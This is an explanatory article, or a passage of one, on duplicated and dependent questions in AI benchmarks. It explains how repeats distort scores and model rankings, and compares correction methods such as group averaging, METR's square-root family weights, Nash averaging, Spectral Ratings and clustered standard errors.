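# Redundant Questions in AI Benchmarks and Whether Smaller Subsets Keep the Same Model Rankings

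## What it means for benchmark questions to overlap

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each separately scored question or task is an item. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam-style questions in subjects from law to medicine, has 14,042 items in its test set, and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, has 1,319. A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks whose scores people report or average together.

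A model's benchmark score is usually the average of its scores on the individual questions, so every question counts equally, even one that repeats another. Many benchmarks contain such repeats, which affect both what the score measures and how many questions one could drop without changing the result.

Any benchmark score is computed from a response matrix, a table with one row per item and one column per model. The invented example below has five items and four models, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the benchmark's makers want to measure competence in arithmetic, anatomy and contract law, and care about all three equally.

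| Item | Content | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Arithmetic: when two trains meet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q2 | Q1 in other words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q3 | Q1 with smaller numbers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q4 | Anatomy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5 | Contract law | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 100% | 40% | 60% | 20% |

In the notation of *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), a model's score is $s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is its score on item $i$ and $N$ is the number of items. The full ranking orders the models by average score, here A, C, B, D. Model C ranks above model B, although B can handle two of the three subjects and C only one, because of C's scores on Q1, Q2 and Q3, which are three versions of one problem.

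### The things people call redundancy

The simplest kind of overlap is an exact copy. Exam boards reuse questions, so benchmarks made from old exams inherit the repeats. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, extracted 629,343 questions from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations, found that 265,736 of them (42%) were reprints from an earlier year, and removed those. TMMLU+, an older benchmark drawn largely from the same source, still has 821 groups of copies, which take up 1,720 of its 23,072 rows. A simple text comparison can miss copies because the answer options often change order between printings, so Huang and colleagues sorted the options before comparing.

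A paraphrase puts the same task in other words and keeps the answer. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve AI models each wrote 35 questions for a shared test, nobody removed repeats, and a human annotator then read all 420. Eleven questions came word for word from more than one model; six models independently wrote the old puzzle about five machines making five widgets. Another 36 clusters each contained rewordings of a single task, including one with seven ways of asking how to change a flat tire. Counting each task once left 346 questions. The paper also found near-identical items in MMLU, an older public benchmark, across subjects that overlap.

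Template items share a structure but differ in their details, and researchers disagree about whether to count them as duplicates. GSM8K has a problem about two trains leaving a station in opposite directions, and *Agents-as-Peers* has one about two trains heading towards each other. Similarity software flagged the pair, but the quantities, the directions and the unknown all differ, and the paper does not accept it as genuine duplication. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a much broader definition. Its instructions to a question-writing model treat two questions as duplicates if they test the same concept or can be solved by the same method, whatever the wording, numbers or scenario. Under that rule, the two train problems might well count as duplicates. A count of duplicates is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which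 definition was used. In the narrower sense, a near-duplicate differs from another item only in wording, numbers or surface detail, so Q2 and Q3 are near-duplicates of Q1, but the two train problems are distinct.

Similar wording can also make different questions look redundant. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, includes one about who won the 2032 US presidential election. It differs from an ordinary question about 2024 by little more than the year, but it was included because nobody can answer it. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces RedundantQA, a small test set built around this problem. Each reference question comes with two paraphrases and two decoys that share many of its words but have different answers.

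Items can also share a source without being versions of each other. Reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, counts 9,622 questions on only 588 passages in DROP, and 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages in RACE-H. A model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Questions can also share a source text that they don't include. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) traces some near-duplicates, within and across benchmarks, to a single text from which people had written different questions. The study trained models on some benchmark questions and held out others. To keep near-duplicates of held-out questions out of the training set, the researchers deleted one question at random for every duplicate they detected.

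Whether translated questions overlap depends on what the benchmark is being used to measure. MGSM consists of the same 250 grade-school maths problems in ten languages, for 2,500 items in all. Most of these are repeats if the aim is to test whether a model can do the arithmetic, but the translations are necessary to test whether it can do so in each language.

Questions can also overlap without sharing any text if they test the same skill. *BenchScope* (2026) found that two benchmarks on a public leaderboard, BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder descendant of MMLU), ranked models in nearly the same order in all seven groups of models examined. More broadly, the paper studies effective dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent differences between models a suite measures. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) separately measures text redundancy (how similar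 prompts are) and ranking redundancy (how similarly two items rank the models), either of which can occur without the other.

Finally, researchers often describe items that every model passes, or every model fails, as redundant, and such items are common. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on 23,250 items from 18 vision-language benchmarks, which test models on images together with text. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. All twelve models failed 695 items, and inspection showed that 27.8% of those were defective, for instance because the answer key was wrong. Huang and colleagues had a language model draft questions about everyday life in Taiwan. Of the 2,665 questions that passed their quality filters, only 1,696 were answered incorrectly by at least one of seven models.

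An evaluator learns little from such items about which current model is better, but they need not duplicate other items. An easy chemistry question and an easy history question may both be useless for ranking today's models without having anything in common. Such items also affect the results differently from duplicates. Adding a sixth item that all four models pass to the small table would change the averages to 100%, 50%, 67% and 33%. Every model would gain one right answer, so the order could not change. Adding a fourth version of the train problem instead, which A and C pass, would increase C's lead over B from one right answer to two.

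### Ability, and the correlation left over

Items in a benchmark ought to agree with one another to some extent, since strong models pass more of them than weak ones do. To tell excess overlap from this ordinary agreement one needs an account of where the ordinary agreement comes from. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, supplies one. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use its two-parameter form, in which the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

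$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty $b$ is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. Its discrimination $a$ sets how steeply that chance rises around $b$, and so how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones.

An item's Fisher information, $I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$, measures how much one answer narrows down the ability of a model at level $\theta$. It peaks at $a^2/4$ when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty ($\theta = b$). With $a = 1$, the peak is 0.25. For a model three units above the item's difficulty, the chance of success $P$ is about 95%, and the information falls to 0.045. Items that every model passes or every model fails are therefore almost useless for ranking.

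The formula also shows a confusion in how the literature uses "redundancy", which some papers apply to items that are uninformative rather than duplicated. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates redundancy by setting the discrimination of some items to zero, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the word for items with low Fisher information. But a duplicate can be highly informative. An exact copy of the most informative item in a benchmark has, taken alone, as much information as the original, so an item's own $a$ and $b$ can't show whether it duplicates another.

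A twin violates a separate assumption, local independence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, define it as the condition that a test-taker's answers are independent of one another once ability is given. Answers can still be correlated across a whole population, because ability varies. For example, suppose half the models in a pool are strong, with a 90% chance of passing either of two unrelated items, and half are weak, with a 30% chance. Given local independence, a strong model passes both items 81% of the time and a weak one 9%, so the rate over the whole pool is 45%. Each item has a pass rate of 60%, so if the answers were independent across the pool, the rate for both would be 36%. The correlation between the items is 0.375 across the pool and zero within either half, so all of it is due to the spread of ability.

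If the second item is replaced with an exact copy of the first and each model repeats its earlier answer, a strong model passes both 90% of the time instead of 81%, and a weak one 30% instead of 9%. Model strength no longer accounts for all the agreement between the two items. The unexplained agreement is called local dependence, and it is the statistical sign of excess overlap.

Raw correlation between items, or between parts of a benchmark, reflects the models tested as much as the questions, so it cannot by itself show that questions overlap. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, define redundancy by how similarly two sets of questions rank models. On MMBench, a vision-language benchmark with many separate skill categories, they found the categories far more redundant among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest, even though the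 questions were the same. They offer the sensible explanation that all skills tend to rise together in weak models.

Two items can have leftover correlation without one copying the other. *A Graphical Diagnostic Classification Model* (Kang, Liu and Ying, 2017) uses an older distinction between two sources of this correlation. In underlying dependence, some items draw on an extra trait that the statistical model leaves out. In surface dependence, items are so alike that they work as a single question, and in the extreme case the answer to the second repeats the answer to the first, whatever the test-taker's ability. Items that test one narrow skill show underlying dependence, while copies and paraphrases show surface dependence. An analyst who ignores either kind will overstate the test's precision, by an amount that statisticians express as a design effect.

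*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked for dependence between items using Yen's Q3, a standard measure that correlates what is left of two items' scores after accounting for ability. It found an average close to zero, with marked dependence in only about 1% of item pairs on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. This suggests little overlap, but an average over all pairs would look much the same if a benchmark consisted of many small clusters of copies.

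Any such analysis of AI data has limits. In the small table, Q4 and Q5 have identical rows although one is about anatomy and the other about law, and four models are far too few to show whether the match is coincidence or dependence. Real studies use more models (Hofmann and colleagues fitted their item parameters on 102), but not always enough. In simulations based on six benchmarks, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*) found that the classical fitting methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. They also found that methods that do scale can give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few models or the models' abilities are unevenly spread.

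### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Suppose an evaluator keeps only Q1, Q4 and Q5, one item per subject. Models A, B, C and D now get three, two, one and zero right, so they rank in that order, whereas the full set ranks them A, C, B, D. Two common statistics measure how similar such rankings are.

Kendall's τ works through all pairs of models. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. Four models make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, B against C, so

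$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

Spearman's ρ uses the distance $d$ that each model moves between two rankings of $n$ models. Without ties, $\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$. Here B and C each move one place, so ρ is 0.8. Because the distances are squared, one long move lowers ρ more than several short moves that add up to the same distance. Both statistics equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and both ignore the size of the gaps between scores.

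They also depend heavily on how many models are compared. The same single swap among 100 models, which make 4,950 pairs, would leave τ at 0.9996. So τ can be that close to 1 even when the wrong model is in first place.

### Two aims for a smaller set of questions

People shorten benchmarks for two reasons, which call for different tests of success. One is to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking at lower cost. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* frames the problem as choosing benchmarks and items so that the ranking on the reduced set is close to the full ranking, as measured by Spearman's ρ. The other reason is to rank models by the ability that the benchmark's makers wanted to measure. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, call the first compression and place the second under benchmark repair, where the original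 result may no longer be the right target.

A subset can both reproduce the full ranking and test what the benchmark's makers wanted to know if that ranking is sound, but not if repeated questions have distorted it. In the small table, Q1, Q2 and Q4 give A three right answers, C two, B one and D none. This subset reproduces the full ranking perfectly (τ = 1) because it keeps a second copy of the train problem and leaves out contract law. Q1, Q4 and Q5 cover every subject once but reach a τ of only 0.67. An evaluator who judges subsets by τ against the full benchmark will therefore pick the first, even though the second is the better test of what the makers wanted to know.

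Repeated questions can affect rankings even when every model answers the same questions. All four models in the table answer the same five items, but C gains from the repeats because it can solve the repeated problem. Uzunoğlu and colleagues make the same point with a biology benchmark in which one branch of the subject dominates, so a model that is good only at that branch will appear to be good at biology overall. *Agents-as-Peers* argues that duplication in its question set "does not favor any agent", which is right in the sense that every model gets the same test, but the repeats can still help some models more than others.

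Whether repeats bias a score depends on what the score is for. If three-fifths of a company's real queries were train problems, the five-item average would be about the right guide for that company, and C would deserve its second place. Unlike the first aim, the second therefore requires someone to state the intended mix of skills, which is probably a large part of why studies so often settle for agreement with the full benchmark.

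Whether a benchmark measures the intended ability is also harder to check, because there is no direct measure of that ability to compare it with. Correlations between items do not solve this problem. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a high average correlation can hide several distinct abilities, and that choosing items to raise it favours redundant ones and narrows what the test covers. Hofmann and colleagues instead test how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same capability. They pair MMLU with ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. Repeated questions peculiar to one benchmark do not improve these predictions. However, the second benchmark is only a proxy for the ability, and it can contain repeats of its own, as MMLU does.

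## How repeated questions change scores and rankings, and how weights can correct this

A plain average gives every item the same weight, so each skill gets a weight equal to its share of the items. If $n_k$ of a benchmark's $N$ items test skill $k$, and a model's average on those items is $s_k$, its score is

$$s = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, s_k.$$

The weights $n_k/N$ apply even if no one chose them. Suppose model A passes three of five items and model B passes two, including one that A fails. A leads by 60% to 40%. If the benchmark then gains four paraphrases of the item that only B passes, and each model repeats its earlier result on all of them, B leads with six of nine (67%) to A's three of nine (33%), though neither model has changed.

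A few duplicate questions have little effect on scores in a large benchmark, since each extra copy changes the gap between two models by at most one right answer. *Spectral Ratings* (Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) found 106 questions that appear twice among MMLU's 14,042. Even if one model passed all 106 and a rival with a similar score failed them all, the extra copies would change the gap by only about 0.75 percentage points. That could change the order of models with close scores, but it could not move a weak model to the top.

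Questions that test the same skill can be much more numerous than copied questions. MMLU has 57 subjects with between 100 and 1,534 questions each, so if every question counts equally, the largest subject has about fifteen times the weight of the smallest. Averaging scores across benchmarks can also give one ability too much weight. The Open LLM Leaderboard counted one ability twice by averaging BBH and MMLU-Pro, which rank models almost identically.

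### An early test on four benchmarks

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested whether such effects change rankings in practice. They evaluated 12 models on ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another), 13 on HellaSwag, 14 on CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and 8 on CNN/Daily Mail (summarising news). Each test used between 1,005 and 1,221 items. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and are now several generations old.

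The researchers first tested whether the questions were related. For every pair of questions, they measured how similar the models' results were. They then randomly shuffled each model's results across the questions, which kept the model's score the same but moved its right answers to different questions, and measured the similarity again. If results were more similar in the real data than in the shuffled data, they treated the questions as related.

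The results depended on the statistic. On CommonsenseQA, pairs at the 95th percentile of similarity were significantly more alike than after shuffling on all three similarity measures. On HellaSwag, the difference was not significant on any of them, with p-values between 0.85 and 0.88. A test comparing the whole distribution of similarities was significant for ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. The real results also formed tighter clusters than the shuffled ones on all four benchmarks, though only slightly on CNN/Daily Mail.

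Even the significant results are weak evidence of duplication, because the shuffle removes differences in difficulty as well as any overlap. Suppose a benchmark has unrelated items, half easy and half hard, and every model has a 90% chance on an easy item and a 30% chance on a hard one. A model gets the same result on two easy items 82% of the time, on two hard items 58% of the time, and on one of each 34% of the time. After shuffling, every item has a pass rate of about 60%, and every pair matches about 52% of the time. The real data contain many pairs that match far more often than any pair in the shuffled data, even though no item repeats another.

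The average over all pairs is 52% both before and after the shuffle, because the average rate of matching depends only on how many items each model passes, which the shuffle doesn't change. Ailem and colleagues used this average as one of their test statistics, so its p-values of 0.52 to 0.60 on the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers are not evidence for or against similarity between items. A better comparison would preserve each item's pass rate as well as each model's score, or would simulate answers from a fitted IRT model. Any similarity beyond what that comparison produces would be local dependence.

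The second step was to change the weights. Ailem and colleagues grouped items with similar results into clusters, picked a representative item from each, and rescored the models in three ways. One version kept only the representatives, so that every cluster counted equally. The other two kept all the items and varied their weights by their distance $d$ from the representative $r$ of their cluster $C$. The version that favours distant items uses

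$$w_i = \frac{d(i, r)}{\sum_{k \in C} d(k, r)} \cdot \frac{|C|}{N},$$

and the version that favours close ones puts $1/d$ in place of $d$. The factor $|C|/N$ keeps each cluster's total weight proportional to its size. A skill that fills 60% of the benchmark still has 60% of the weight, so of the three versions only the first corrects for repetition between clusters. For a cluster of exact copies, all the distances are zero and neither formula yields a weight at all.

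Under these schemes, some models moved by as many as five places, a large change among at most 14 models. However, it is hard to attribute this change to repeated questions. The schemes cluster items by the models' results rather than by content, so items that every model passes fall into one cluster whether they concern cooking or geography. Keeping one item per cluster also shortens the test, which reorders closely matched models by chance.

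Ailem and colleagues also drew 100,000 sets of weights uniformly at random from all sets that add up to one. A model's score varied by up to 10% on ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, about half of the weightings reversed the order of the top two models.

Statisticians call this procedure the Bayesian bootstrap and use it to estimate sampling error. For a model with score $s$ on $N$ right-or-wrong items, the weighted score has a standard deviation of

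$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N+1}},$$

which is 1.4 percentage points for a score of 60% on 1,200 items. Among 100,000 draws, the highest and lowest should each lie a little over four standard deviations from the middle, about 12 points apart. For a model that scores 80%, they should lie about 10 points apart. The reported swings are therefore close to what sampling error alone produces. They would also be the same size if half of the items were copies of the other half, since the formula contains nothing about how items relate to one another. The reversals on ANLI show that the top two models were practically tied.

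Ailem and colleagues also tested whether items with similar wording produced similar results. They found a significant link only on CNN/Daily Mail, where, for example, models that did well on one article about the economy tended to do well on others. ANLI showed no such link, but it includes notes in which people explain why a model went wrong, such as poor arithmetic, and items with similar notes did produce similar results. The researchers conclude that shared causes of failure probably matter more than shared wording. Grouping items by text can therefore produce quite different clusters, and so different weights, than grouping them by results.

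### Equal weight for each group

The most direct correction is to average within each group of similar items and then across the groups. With $K$ groups the score becomes

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k.$$

If the three versions of the train problem in the previous section's table count as one group, and anatomy and contract law count as one group each, A scores 100%, B 67%, C 33% and D 11%. B now ranks above C, as it should if the three subjects matter equally. Adding another copy of the train problem that A and C pass and B fails would not change their scores.

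Real benchmarks rarely come with such clean groups. In MMLU, the subjects are the obvious groups to use, and some leaderboards average by subject. Kaisers and colleagues compared averaging by subject with averaging by question on the 76 models with complete MMLU results in HELM, a project that publishes evaluation data. Changing the method reversed the order of 55 of the 2,850 pairs of models, for a Kendall's τ of 0.96. However, averaging by subject does not remove duplicate questions. Of the 106 questions that appear twice, 78 appear once under clinical knowledge and once under college medicine, so the subject average counts them in both places.

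Giving each group equal weight also makes small groups influential. A question in MMLU's smallest subject then counts fifteen times as much as one in the largest, so a few lucky answers in the smallest subject can noticeably move a model's score. An evaluator who worries about both repetition and noise might want a weighting between equal weight per question and equal weight per group.

### METR's task families

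METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses such a compromise to estimate time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and many belong to families of similar tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and gave each task a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks in its family. The whole family then has a weight of $\sqrt{n}$, so a family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a single unrelated task, compared with 20 times if every task had equal weight.

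The square root reduces the effect of repetition but does not remove it. In the small table, it gives B 54% and C 46%, which puts B ahead. But if the benchmark contained five versions of the train problem that C could solve, their combined weight would be $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, compared with 2 for the two items that B passes, and C would lead again.

METR has kept the rule for a larger set of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Its March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices gives the same formula (METR, 2026), and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the larger set as following the original methodology.

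The weights make little difference to METR's published time horizons. In 2026, METR found that dropping them changed the horizons by less than 10%, whereas the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in each direction. METR's earlier post, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), reported a larger gap between the original horizons and those estimated from overall success rates, though the estimates were usually within 25% of the originals. METR thought the weighting probably explained most of that gap. The 2026 figure is the better guide because the 2025 comparison also changed the estimation method.

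Kwa and colleagues justify the rule only as a way to reduce the influence of large families. Whether the square root is the right amount of reduction depends on how strongly results within a family are correlated. Suppose each pair of tasks in a family has correlation $\rho$, tasks in different families are independent, and all families estimate the same underlying success rate. The most precise overall average then gives a family of $n$ tasks a total weight proportional to

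$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

This equals $n$ when the tasks are unrelated and 1 when they are perfect copies. It equals $\sqrt{n}$ only when $\rho = 1/(\sqrt{n}+1)$, which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.18 for a family of twenty. The square root therefore suits families whose tasks become less alike as the family grows. That may be roughly true of METR's tasks, but it would be a poor assumption for a benchmark with many paraphrases of the same questions.

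Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks in 79 families and treated the weights as defining the population of tasks being measured. Equal weight per task suits someone who wants to know how a model will do on a task drawn at random from the set, while equal weight per family suits someone who will first draw a family at random. Square-root weighting lies between the two, and the population it describes is harder to identify.

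One of their statistical models does not use the square root. It treats a task's difficulty as the sum of three parts: one that depends on how long the task takes people, a shift shared by the whole family, and a remainder specific to the task. If all the tasks in a family are unexpectedly hard for AI, the shared shift can account for this instead of a separate remainder for each task. The model then predicts success on a new task from a new family. It fitted METR's held-out data better than the standard approach under all three weightings, but much of the improvement came from a more flexible curve linking human time to difficulty, so the result does not isolate the effect of how the model handles families.

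### Weights from a game between models and tasks

To use family labels, someone must first define the families. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging, which derives the weights from the results alone. The method uses a game between two players. One picks a mix of models to raise the average score, and the other picks a mix of tasks to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix. The tasks' shares in that equilibrium become their weights, and each model's rating is its average score under those weights.

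The small table shows how this deals with copies. With model A left out, the first player chooses between B and C. C passes every version of the train problem and nothing else, while B passes only anatomy and contract law. The first player can score above 50% by picking C if the second player puts more than half the weight on the train problem, or by picking B if the second player puts less than half there. The second player therefore puts exactly half the total weight on the train problem, however many copies of it the benchmark contains, and B and C tie at 50%.

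A tie may not be the right answer, since B can handle two subjects and C only one. But the models' results on anatomy and contract law are identical, so the two subjects together get the same weight as the train problem. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect differences between tasks unless those differences affect the models in the pool.

A single model that gets everything right can undo the correction for all the others, as happens when A is put back. The first player can then always score 100% by choosing A, so every mix of tasks is an equilibrium for the second. In such cases, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, which means the most even mix. Here that gives each of the five items a weight of one fifth, which is the same as the plain average. C is then ahead of B, and the three versions of the train problem count in full.

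Balduzzi and colleagues also apply the idea to contests between models, where a copied competitor can distort ratings just as a copied question can. In their example, three agents beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors. Adding a second copy of one agent makes plain averaging favour one of the other two. Nash averaging divides the copied agent's one-third share of the weight equally between the two copies and still rates all the agents equally.

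The researchers also re-examined real data on 20 agents playing 54 Atari video games, with a human baseline counted as one of the agents. Under Nash averaging, the human tied for first place with the best programs, and the researchers inferred that the set of games was skewed towards those that programs play well. The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, since all agents with a positive share in an equilibrium must have the same rating. The data did show that the human was one of these agents, which means the chosen mix included games on which human skill still mattered.

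The weights can also change abruptly. In another of the paper's examples, with three agents, a small change in the results crosses a threshold and one agent's rating drops from 0 to −1.5. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when many are available, and that a rule that ignores copies leaves an evaluator no way to give an important task more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues had themselves warned that the method takes control away from the user.

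Its appeal is that evaluators can add data freely. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which develops a later method of the same kind, argues that ratings unaffected by copies remove the need to curate a benchmark and so scale well to the wide variety of prompts given to language models. This is a real advantage if the copies are exact, but the argument is weaker for near-copies, because chance differences in the answers can make two versions of one question look like different tasks.

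### Weights from the text of the questions

Spectral Ratings, the method that Kaisers and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose, takes its weights from the questions' text instead of the models' results. It represents each question by an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Call question $i$'s embedding $v_i$, scaled to length one, and let $d$ be how many numbers it contains. If $V$ is the table with one embedding per row, the question's weight is

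$$w_i = \frac{h_i}{d}, \qquad h_i = v_i^{\top}\left(V^{\top}V + \gamma I\right)^{-1} v_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the question's statistical leverage, which is lower when more of the other questions point in the same direction as $v_i$. The constant $\gamma$ limits the correction. The correction applies in full when $\gamma$ is zero, and as $\gamma$ grows the ranking approaches that of the plain average.

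In the simplest case, the method gives each group of questions equal weight. Kaisers and colleagues imagine three unrelated questions. A generalist model scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on them, averaging 0.57, and a specialist scores 0, 0 and 1, averaging 0.33. Adding two copies of the third question lowers the generalist's plain average to 0.38 and raises the specialist's to 0.60. With $\gamma = 0$, each of the three copies has a leverage of one third, so together they count as one question, and the spectral ratings stay at 0.57 and 0.33.

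Kaisers and colleagues also prove a limit on what exact copies can do. As the number of copies grows without end, a model's rating changes by

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(r - \hat{r}\right),$$

where $r$ is the model's result on the copied question and $\hat{r}$ is the result that the other data predict in that direction. Their MMLU embeddings have 768 numbers each, so if results lie between 0 and 1 the change can never exceed 0.13 percentage points. Under a plain average, by contrast, enough copies would push the score all the way to $r$.

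For small sets of copies the correction is much weaker than this limit suggests. If a question has leverage $h$ when it appears once, $n$ copies of it together have

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)h}$$

times the weight of the single question. This has the same form as the expression for METR's families, with leverage in place of correlation. On MMLU, 14,042 questions share 768 directions, so with $\gamma = 0$ the average leverage is about 0.055. Two copies of a typical question then count 1.9 times as much as one. Spectral Ratings therefore leave most of MMLU's 106 duplicated questions with nearly double weight. The discount becomes substantial only for clusters of around twenty or more, or for questions on topics that little else in the benchmark covers.

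Near-copies loosen the limit further, because each one points in a slightly different direction and adds a little weight there. In a simulation, Kaisers and colleagues started with 100 questions and added rewordings of one that favoured a specialist model. The specialist overtook a generalist after about 100 rewordings on the plain average and about 10,000 on the spectral rating. The rewordings were very close to the original, at angles of roughly 4 to 5 degrees. On MMLU, the researchers count questions as approximate clones at angles of up to 27.4 degrees, where the protection should be weaker.

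With $\gamma = 10$, the method changed the ranking of the 76 models on MMLU only slightly. It reversed 21 of the 2,850 pairs of models relative to the plain average (τ = 0.99) and left the top ten in the same order. Averaging over subjects reversed more than twice as many pairs. Kaisers and colleagues present the method as favouring models with broader abilities, but they have no outside measure of breadth to show that the 21 reversals were improvements. The small change is some reassurance that the kind of crowding these embeddings capture does not much affect MMLU's overall ranking. It cannot show that duplicates are harmless, because the method barely discounts pairs of duplicate questions.

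### When repetition is worth keeping

All these corrections assume that a frequent kind of question has more weight than it deserves. That assumption is wrong when the repeats match real use, as they would for the company in the previous section whose queries were mostly train problems. Giving the repeats less weight would then make the score a worse predictor of the model's performance in practice. Ailem and colleagues similarly write that no distribution of prompts is right for every application.

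Whether repeated questions should count in full depends partly on where they came from. Repeats in a random sample of real requests reflect demand, but repeats that arose because an exam board reprinted a question, or because several question-writers thought of the same old puzzle, do not. Many benchmarks combine both kinds of material, and then about the best an evaluator can do is state the intended mix and weight the items to match it.

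An evaluator who wants to give repeated questions less weight must still decide which questions count as similar. Methods differ on this as much as on how far to reduce the weight.

| Method | Weight of $n$ exact copies, if one item counts as 1 | What makes items similar |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $n$ | Not considered |
| Equal weight per group | 1 | Membership of a group chosen by the evaluator |
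| METR's family weights | $\sqrt{n}$ | Membership of a task family |
| Nash averaging | Same as for one item, if the equilibrium is unique | The models' results |
| Spectral Ratings | $n/(1+(n-1)h)$ | Closeness of the embeddings |

Kaisers and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings inherit the faults of the embedding they use, and their examples from MMLU show that deciding which questions are duplicates still leaves much room for judgement. They flag 740 questions as exact or approximate clones. One pair differs only by a stray space. Another asks which country emitted the most carbon dioxide in 2017, first in total and then per person. A third asks what is true of a price ceiling and what is true of a price floor, and a fourth asks two different questions about the same letter from a Chinese emperor. Most people would count the first pair as one question, but the carbon dioxide questions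 have different answers. A model that confuses totals with per-person figures will fail one of them, and merging the two would hide that mistake.

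## How much information dependent questions carry

Dependence between questions also makes a score less precise than you would expect from the number of questions, even if every question belongs in the benchmark. A score is precise if it would change little had the benchmark's makers written different questions of the same kind. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the actual questions and the average over that population. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

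### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ items in clusters of $m$, such as $m$ questions about each passage. Each item's score has variance $\sigma^2$, two items in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and different clusters are independent. The total score on one cluster then has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2,$$

because the cluster contains $m$ items and $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of items, and each pair adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. Adding up the $n/m$ clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average score:

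$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

Independent items would give $\sigma^2/n$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey statistics that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally precise:

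$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, the design effect rises from 1 to $m$, and the effective sample size falls from $n$ to $n/m$, the number of clusters. For example, 1,000 items in clusters of ten with $\rho = 0.3$ have a design effect of 3.7, so they carry as much information as about 270 independent items. For a model that scores 60%, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if all 1,000 items were independent.

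When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* recommends using the average size for $m$. This works if the sizes are similar, but if they vary a lot, the average understates how much information is lost to dependence, because most items are then in the larger clusters.

### Miller's clustered standard error

Miller recommends a formula that needs neither equal clusters nor a separate estimate of $\rho$. If $e_{ic}$ is the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$ minus the model's average score, the clustered standard error is

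$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{naive}} + \frac{\sum_c \sum_{i \neq j} e_{ic}\, e_{jc}}{n^2}}.$$

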